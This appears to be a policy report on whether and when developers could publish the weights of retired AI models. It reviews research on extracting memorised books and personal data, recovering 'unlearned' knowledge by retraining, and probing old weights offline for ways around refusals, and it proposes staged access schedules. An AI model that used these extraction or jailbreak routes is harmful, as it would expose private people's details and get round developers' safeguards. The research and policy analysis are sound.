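During training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Its weights mostly encode general knowledge, such as grammar and common facts, but they also encode some passages almost word for word, particularly those that appear many times. Researchers call this memorisation, and they call it extraction when they get the model to reproduce such a passage. A failed attempt at extraction doesn't show that the passage is absent from the weights.

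Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from a book and calculated the chance that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this about every ten characters throughout the book and counted a passage as extractable if the chance was at least one in 1,000. By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 96% of the first Harry Potter book. Given only the book's first few words, it also generated a nearly exact copy of the whole text. But for most of the 200 books, the model had memorised less than 2% of the text.

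Closed models memorise books too. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) recovered 95.8% of the same Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The extraction settings differed between models, so these figures aren't a ranking of the companies. Most of the experiments recovered 10% or less of a book.

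Publishing the weights would make extraction easier, because anyone could then train the model further. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o normally reproduced about 7% of the words in 81 copyrighted books. After further training on Haruki Murakami's novels, GPT-4o and two other models reproduced text by more than 30 other authors, in some cases over 80% of a book. These percentages overstate how much readable text came out, because the measure counts any match of five words or more, and about three-quarters of the matching text in these tests came in runs of fewer than ten words. But some runs exceeded 460 words, which can't be chance.

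### How much personal data do weights contain?

Maricato (2026), in *Leak It*, tested Pythia, a family of open research models, on 500 documents from its training data that each contained a real email address or phone number. Maricato gave each model the text just before the address or number and sampled 32 continuations per document. The largest model tested, with 6.9 billion weights, reproduced the exact address or number for 83 documents (16.6%), not counting any that it also produced after unrelated text. The smallest model did so for 5.6%.

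Some of those 83 may have been correct guesses, since many email addresses are based on the owner's name, which often appears just before the address. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three models across 32 languages. The largest model reproduced only 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers, mostly where the prompt already revealed much of the answer. Without such prompts, the rate fell to nearly zero.

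In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) largely avoided this problem by discarding addresses that followed common patterns. They tested models on 200 of the remaining addresses from the emails of the American energy company Enron. DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open-weight model, produced 15.5% of them. After further training on factual questions that contained no personal data, it produced 37%. The researchers found no sign in these tests that this training made models invent addresses.

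So some weights do contain real people's details, and a test just before publication could miss more than half of what later training would bring out. The Enron emails are unusual, though, because they have been public for years. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, studied 200 people and 15 models and found that models memorised more about people with a larger web presence. Someone who rarely appears online is probably safer, but they can't learn from an average rate whether a particular model contains their phone number.

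### What could competitors learn?

Published weights can also reveal the examples a developer used to teach a model to follow instructions or solve problems. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted OLMo 2 with little more than the marker that opens a user's turn. Many of the outputs closely matched real training examples, which the researchers could check because OLMo 2's training data is public.

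They then trained another model on about 930,000 of these outputs. It scored 78% on a school mathematics test, compared with 74% for a model trained on the original examples, but it was worse at following precise instructions, scoring 50% compared with 66%. The method requires control over the prompt's format, which closed services don't normally allow. Publishing the weights would therefore give competitors something they could not easily get from the service.

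A rival could learn more by comparing two versions of a model. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) used only the weights from before and after fine-tuning to select public documents as substitute training data. On a news-sorting task, a model trained on these documents reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for random documents and 88% for the real data. A developer that published only the final version would not give rivals this comparison.

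These secrets should lose value quickly, because rivals catch up within months and have little reason to copy a method they have already improved on. But a developer may reuse the same training examples for years, so the closure period should probably start when it stops using them. The thirty years that British law allows for commercial interests in public records would be far too long for most AI methods.

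### Weaknesses that newer models share

Attackers may be able to use a retired model to find weaknesses in its successors. Cooper and colleagues found that newer Llama models typically memorised more of particular books than older ones of similar size, so someone trying to extract text from a new version could sensibly start with passages extracted from an old one. Someone with the old weights could also look for ways around the model's refusals in private, then try them on the company's current service.

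It is less clear how often behavioural weaknesses pass from one model to the next. In experiments on "subliminal learning", researchers told one model to be obsessed with cats and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added weights. If that is right, the experiments provide little evidence about what a company's next model will inherit.

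Like a weak point in a building, a weakness that old weights share with newer models stops being sensitive once it no longer exists. For models, this means once the last one with the weakness is out of service. But an AI developer controls when that happens, and could postpone it indefinitely by building each new model on the previous one.

### The model's own interests

Anthropic preserves weights partly in case its models have interests of their own. In a pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement. It asked the company to standardise the interviews and to support users who valued a particular model. Anthropic did both, but doesn't commit to acting on the preferences that models express.

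If models have interests, publishing their weights could affect those interests, because anyone could then modify or run the models in ways their developer would not allow. No source suggests how long such an interest would last. A developer could at least ask a model about publication in its retirement interview, though the answer may largely reflect the model's training.

| What the weights may contain | What ends the sensitivity | Likely time |
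|---|---|---|
| Training methods and examples | Rivals overtake them, or the developer stops using them | Months to a few years |
| Dangerous capabilities | Open models match them | Months to years, and hard to predict |
| Weaknesses shared with newer models | The last model with the weakness leaves service | Years, possibly with no end |
| Personal data | The people concerned die | Up to about a century |
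| Copyrighted text | The copyright expires or the owner gives permission | Usually 70 years after the author's death, without permission |
| The model's own interests | Unknown | Unknown |

### Could a developer black out part of a model?

Under the White House order on classified information, agencies must mark which portions of a document are classified. If only a small part is secret, they should put it in a separate addendum where practicable, so that the rest can circulate. This works because each secret has its own place on the page, whereas a model doesn't store a person's phone number in a separate place. Researchers have linked some facts to particular parts of a network, but those parts also contribute to other answers.

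Machine unlearning tries to do the same job by adjusting the weights. The strictest version, exact unlearning, must produce a model statistically the same as one trained without the data, according to *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026). A developer could achieve this by retraining from scratch without the data, but for a leading model that would be very expensive, and historians would then be studying a new model that nobody had used.

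Cheaper unlearning methods start from the finished weights. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes between models that no longer give an answer, models whose internal traces of it are weaker, and models that have no traces left. Many existing methods only stop the model from giving the answer, leaving information in the weights that could be recovered.

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained small decoders to read the internal layers of models that had been treated to make them forget information. Asked the year of a party mentioned in a news story, one treated model wrongly answered 2004, but a decoder attached to an earlier layer gave the correct year, 2005. With every existing method they tested on news articles, much of the supposedly forgotten information also returned after 75 steps of further training on a small part of it.

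An attacker who knows a few of the facts removed from a model could retrain the model on them and recover many they did not know. In the usual test, researchers retrain the model on some of the removed facts and then ask about others. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites an evaluation in which more than 88% of the removed knowledge came back.

Newer methods do better, though not well enough for a permanent release. Reisizadeh and colleagues designed one that targets the internal traces directly. After retraining, word-for-word recall was 61% lower than with an earlier method built to resist retraining, but recall of facts was only 19% lower. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* that a developer can save its unlearning adjustment and reapply it with little compute after further training. This could help a developer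 that keeps the weights and lets others use the model, but someone who has downloaded the weights has no reason to reapply the adjustment.

### Removing data before training

Protection lasts longer if the developer acts before or during training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering dangerous material out of the training data made models more than ten times as resistant to tampering as the best methods applied after training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens.

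*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went further by suppressing a subject throughout training, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. An attacker needed about 2.1 million tokens of medical text to make a suppressed model with a billion weights predict medical papers as well as an ordinary one, compared with 0.1 million after filtering alone. That is about twenty times as much text, but still only about 0.01% of what was originally used to train the model.

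Filtering training data should work better for isolated personal details than for a whole field of knowledge. If a phone number never appeared in the data, further training on other material cannot recover it. Filtering cannot help with models already in the archive, because their training is over.

### The longest closure

Suppose the American rule that the longest closure prevails applied to a model retired in 2027. The model's training methods stop being sensitive in 2028, open models match its dangerous capabilities by 2030, and the last successor with the same weaknesses leaves service in 2033. But the training data, collected in 2025, includes parents' posts about their newborn children. Under Britain's 100-year closure for census returns, the weights would stay closed until 2125, regardless of the other three dates. Even the American 72-year census rule would keep them closed until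 2097.

Copyright could last longer still, but it is a different kind of obstacle, because a published book isn't secret. Unless the owners gave permission or a legislature created an exception, the developer would take a legal risk by releasing the weights. Ahmed and colleagues note a German ruling, then under appeal, that memorised text inside a model can infringe copyright. American courts have not accepted that argument, but Cooper and colleagues point out that if one did, it could award up to $150,000 per work and might order the model destroyed.

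Applied literally, the longest-closure rule would close almost every large model for a lifetime, since nearly all of them were trained on web pages about living people. The rule is tolerable for paper documents because agencies can often release the harmless passages separately, but they can't do this with weights.

### Is the same data already public?

One objection to a lifetime closure is that it would protect very little, because people can already download models trained on much of the same text. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 memorised largely the same books (correlations between models were at least 0.90) and the same parts of each book. Anyone can download DeepSeek-V3.1, so publishing GPT-4o would add less to what people can extract than its own extraction rate suggests.

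But models that learned from similar text don't always memorise the same amount of it. Cooper and colleagues put memorisation of the novel *The Alchemist* at about 49% for Llama 3.1 70B, and at 4% and 6% for two other open models of similar size. Developers also have sources of their own. Anthropic, for example, bought and scanned millions of printed books to train Claude, and other developers may never have used some of them. The overlap between models could be smaller for information about private individuals than for bestsellers, since one model might memorise a phone number that appeared on two web pages and another might not.

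Old weights could stay sensitive even if each fact in them came from a public page. The White House order lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal a connection that none of them reveals alone. A model could similarly connect a person's name, employer and illness from three different websites.

The objection is strong enough to rule out a blanket closure, but each model still needs a marginal-risk test for its data as well as its capabilities. The developer is well placed to run this test because it has the training data and can look for the people most at risk. It could select 10,000 private details and try to extract them from both the archived model and the best open models, after giving every model the same further training. If the archived model produced 300 of the details and the open models produced 280 of those, publication would newly expose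 20. The developer could not redact those 20, so it would have to keep the whole model closed or decide that the model's historical value justified the harm to the people exposed.

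## Could archived weights be opened in stages, and should they be?

A developer could open a retired model in stages, and probably should for most models. It could publish records about the model within months, let vetted researchers study the weights on the developer's computers, and later restore supervised use for everyone. Public download should come last because nobody can reverse it, and some models may never reach that stage. No leading developer has committed to a schedule like this. A badly designed schedule could encourage companies to delete old weights before anyone else studied them.

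### What researchers need

Most research on old models doesn't require a copy of the weights. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published work and interviewed AI researchers about the access they relied on. Studies of what a model can do mostly needed only the ability to prompt it and read its answers, preferably with the option of some further training. Repeating a medical experiment that used a model takes little more, as long as the version hasn't changed and the original paper recorded its prompts and settings. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* also counts that record as essential.

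Interpretability research, the study of how a network produces its answers, needs much deeper access. Researchers have to read the weights and the signals passing through the network, then change them and observe the effect. Bucknall and Trager found that some researchers had dropped projects because they couldn't get suitable access to the most capable models.

| Research question | Access needed | Must a copy leave the developer? |
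|---|---|---|
| Does a published result hold up? | Prompts and answers from the same version | No |
| Could someone train the model to do harm? | Further training | No |
| How does the network produce an answer? | Reading and changing the weights and internal signals | No, if the developer provides the tools |
| Is this really the model that the public used? | A copy to compare it with | Yes, to at least one trusted outsider |
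| Can anyone study the model after the developer closes? | The weights and the software to run them | Yes, to at least one other holder |

According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), a developer can allow even the deepest access through an API or on its own premises, without the weights leaving its servers. Most outside evaluators, however, can only send prompts and read the answers. They also have little time before a model's release. Evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the European Union's code of practice suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. A retired model has no launch date, so researchers could study it for as long as the developer was willing to keep it running.

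Someone with deep access, who can examine a model's internal signals, may be able to reconstruct parts of the model or, in extreme cases, its weights. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study that Google supported, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) also identify the risks of stolen login details and access that continues after the project ends. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage such risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and logs of everything a visitor does.

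Several proposals would make this kind of research routine. Bucknall and Trager want developers to build a research API that keeps older model versions available and allows further training. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) asks policymakers to set up a programme with an independent mediator. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* suggests that governments could require developers to let outsiders study any widely used model.

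*Beyond the Binary* would go further and let credentialed researchers download some of the riskier models, much as UK Biobank shares medical data with approved scientists. Downloads would suit universities with their own computers, but a leak from any one university would end the closure for everyone. Supervised access on the holder's machines seems the better starting point.

### The June 2026 order

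The American government already uses staged access for some new models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House executive order of 2 June 2026, sets up a voluntary three-step arrangement. A developer first gives the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days, then shares it with trusted partners that it and the government choose together, and finally releases it more widely. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on a classified test of hacking ability.

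A staged release can move quickly. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and by 8 July the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank, a critic of the administration, doubts that the arrangement is voluntary. Two weeks before OpenAI's launch, the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, forcing the company to withdraw them from public use. After that, OpenAI had an obvious reason to cooperate, whatever the order says about licensing.

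Outsiders can't judge whether the government's decisions were sound. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the detailed framework was still unpublished on 13 October. People briefed on it told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it requires high-security storage and detailed access logs, but doesn't clearly define which models count as state of the art or as national security risks. Axios also found that it has no process for companies to report incidents publicly before a model's release. The storage and logging requirements would suit archived weights. A schedule for retired models would also need published criteria and reasons, especially since urgency would rarely excuse secrecy.

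### An illustrative schedule

The schedule below is only an illustration, assembled from rules that archives and governments already use. Five keyholders make its decisions, and any four of them can unlock an encrypted copy of the weights. None of them works for the developer or its rivals, so unlike most members of the Appeals Panel, they have no secrets of their own at stake.

| | Records about the model | Restricted access | Wider supervised use | Public download |
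|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Three months after retirement | Six months after retirement | One year after retirement | At least two years after retirement, once two open models from other developers have matched it on every named danger for a year |
| Who decides? | The developer, with appeal to the keyholders | The keyholders | The developer, with appeal to the keyholders | Four of the five keyholders |
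| Who has to prove their case? | The developer, for each passage it withholds | Applicants, for their own project; the developer, if it wants to refuse everyone | The developer, if it wants to refuse | Whoever proposes publication |
| Permitted exemptions | Dangerous instructions, personal data, and trade secrets for up to three years | A danger that supervision can't control | A danger that filters can't control, for a year at a time | None from the test |
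| What stops it? | Nothing stops the release as a whole | A security breach or new danger, with a decision by the keyholders within 60 days | The same | An unmatched danger, a failed retest, or private data that open models don't reveal; after publication, nothing |

Who bears the burden of proof depends on whether a mistake can be corrected. A developer can end a researcher's access or switch off a service, so it must justify keeping either closed, just as an American agency must justify keeping records classified after 25 years. Publishing the weights is permanent, so whoever wants it must show that it is safe enough. If nobody acts, the records, research access and supervised service open on their scheduled dates, but the weights stay closed to download. The keyholders must reconsider a refusal at least every two years and publish their reasons.

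The records would include test results, known failures, the dates of each version and the standing instructions the developer gave the model. These are ordinary documents, so the developer can black out a passage and release the rest. Some passages would need to be blacked out, because full test transcripts may describe specific pathogens or ways around current safeguards.

Supervised public use comes after research access mainly because of cost. The public could use the model until the day it retired, so danger will seldom justify keeping the service closed for long. A year gives the developer time to move the model to cheaper hardware and update its filters. The developer might run the service for only a few days each month.

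### One model, two outcomes

Suppose a developer retires an imaginary model, Alder, in March 2027, and its listed dangers are that it could help with hacking and biological weapons. In the first case, open models soon match Alder's abilities in both areas. In the second, they match them just as quickly, but a researcher finds a danger that nobody had listed.

| Date | Open models soon match Alder | A new danger appears |
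|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | The developer retires Alder | The same |
| June 2027 | The developer publishes the records | The same |
| September 2027 | Restricted access begins; two open models now match Alder in hacking | The same |
| November 2027 | Research continues | A researcher finds that Alder is exceptionally good at sabotaging power-grid controls; the developer suspends access |
| December 2027 | Two open models match Alder in biology | The same |
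| January 2028 | Research continues | The keyholders add grid sabotage to the list and let a small team resume work offline |
| March 2028 | Supervised public use begins | The keyholders give the developer a year to build a filter |
| December 2028 | Both matches have held for a year | The same, but grid sabotage is still unmatched |
| March 2029 | The two-year minimum ends and the keyholders publish the weights | Supervised use begins with the filter; the keyholders refuse publication |
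| October 2030 | – | Two open models match Alder in grid sabotage |
| March 2031 | – | The keyholders refuse again, because the match is only five months old |
| October 2031 | – | The match has held for a year and the keyholders publish the weights |

Alder opens after 24 months in the first case and after 55 months in the second. If open models had never matched it in grid sabotage, it would have stayed unavailable for download indefinitely, though researchers could still have used it.

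Before either publication, testers would train Alder to do as much harm as possible, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and check it for private data. Suppose they pick 10,000 private details at random from the training data and find none that Alder reveals but open models don't. The true rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000, at 95% confidence. If the training data contained ten million such details, publication might newly expose up to about 3,000 of them. The keyholders would have to decide whether to accept that risk, because no practical sample would rule it out.

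The second case turns out well only because a researcher was testing the model. If the researcher had made the discovery in April 2029, after publication, nobody could have acted on it. An unpopular model might attract no researchers, so the keyholders shouldn't treat two years without a reported problem as evidence of safety unless people had spent that time testing the model.

### Open on a fixed date

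A fixed date is the hardest rule for a developer to manipulate. If every model opened ten years after retirement, a developer couldn't hold back the embarrassing ones. Ten years also looks cautious, because it is more than eight times as long as the roughly 14 months open models took to catch up with GPT-4 in general ability. Rivals would gain little from methods that old, and every company would face the same rule.

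This case depends on developers continuing to publish strong open models. According to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*, officials told AI companies in August 2026 that they might extend the June framework to open-weight models, which it then exempted. If governments severely restricted such releases, open models might take decades to catch up with the archived ones, but the ten-year closure period would still end on schedule. Publishing the archived weights could then give attackers something they couldn't get anywhere else.

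Scientists would also wait a long time to check published work. In the study of retired models, the median biomedical paper appeared 538 days before its model was retired, so under this rule an independent laboratory would get the weights about eleven and a half years after publication. The Dutch developer's *Proposal* for Gemini 2.5 avoids this by setting the release date at shutdown, but that removes the safety margin.

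### Open when the capability is common

Once attackers can download two models that are better than an archived model at everything dangerous, keeping the archived model closed protects nobody and denies historians and scientists access to it. This test could open many models within two or three years, while keeping exceptionally dangerous ones closed for as long as they remained so. It therefore protects against known dangers better than any fixed release date.

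It protects no better against dangers that nobody has identified, and it lets the least cautious developers set the timing. *Beyond the Binary* gives the example of DeepSeek, which let anyone download a model that outscored Claude Opus 4 on general benchmarks. If the model had led by a similar margin on weapons-related tests, Anthropic's caution with Opus 4 would have been largely futile.

A developer that wanted to hide an embarrassing model could keep adding obscure dangers to the list until one had no match. Developers should therefore have to set the list when they retire a model, and only the keyholders should be able to extend it. As for competition, Fortune (2026) reported that smaller and open-source companies worried that government frameworks could entrench closed models. Opening old models would help these companies slightly, though by then they could download better ones.

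### Allow research but never download

Supervised access provides most of the scientific benefit and can end as soon as something goes wrong. The American census research centres have worked this way for decades. Many researchers would have little use for a download anyway. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, at full precision required at least $300,000 worth of processors. A small university that couldn't afford them would benefit more from a shared facility.

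Competitors would learn less this way than by downloading the weights, especially if the facility excluded their staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but stay out of their own organisation's competitive decisions. Such teams could let experts from rival companies take part.

The weakness is accountability. A developer that chooses its own researchers can turn away its critics, and outsiders can't easily confirm that the model on its servers is the one the public used. Independent keyholders would solve much of this by approving applicants and comparing the model with their deposited copy. But someone would have to pay for the machines and staff for as long as anyone wanted to use the model. If the funding stopped, so would the research, even on a model that had been harmless for twenty years.

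### Never open

The case for permanent closure begins with the dangers that testers may have missed and those that future training methods could create. Publishing any particular old model has a modest benefit, but the worst outcome is very bad and irreversible. Even supervised research gives more people the chance to steal the weights or leak a dangerous finding. *Beyond the Binary* accepts that some future models may never be safe to release openly.

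Historians could still have the published records and a large sample of the model's answers, like the collections in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*. But a sample preserves only the answers to questions people thought to ask, and a historian in 2045 may want to know how a 2025 model treated a subject that nobody in 2025 found interesting. Interpretability researchers also can't do much with text alone.

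Permanent closure is also bad for accountability, since only the developer's staff could check its past claims about a model, and rivals and critics could never see the evidence. It would also give almost no protection for an ordinary model that open ones have long overtaken. The case for permanent closure is much stronger when a model has a proven danger that nothing else matches, but the illustrative schedule would keep such a model closed too.

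### Would developers delete the weights?

A developer due to release a model's weights might delete them first, especially if the release could expose it to copyright claims or reveal a danger it had missed. No leading developer has a binding release date yet, so we can only guess how strong this temptation would be. Storage costs give little reason to delete weights, since Grok 2's files would fit on an ordinary hard drive, and companies may want to keep old models for their own research.

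A fixed date probably creates the strongest incentive, because the developer knows exactly when it will lose control. Waiting until the capability is common weakens the incentive a little, since the model has lost most of its commercial value by then, but it still contains the copyrighted text. Research access without download prevents rivals from getting the weights, though a researcher could still publish something damaging. Permanent closure removes the fear of disclosure, but few outsiders would notice if the weights disappeared.

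The best safeguard is to separate the duty to keep weights from any decision to open them. A developer could place an encrypted copy in escrow when it launches a model, before it knows whether the model will prove embarrassing. It would then need the keyholders' agreement and a public notice to destroy the weights. This would still allow it to delete a model too dangerous to store, as Häggström wants.

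Notice before retirement would also help. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for its public models, according to *When the Model Retires* (2026). If developers also had to say when they gave notice whether they would keep the weights, researchers could object or at least collect samples. Legislatures could limit the damages a developer might owe over copyrighted text found through approved research, though authors would reasonably oppose that.

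A voluntary deposit would cover only the developers willing to make one, and they are probably the least likely to delete anything.
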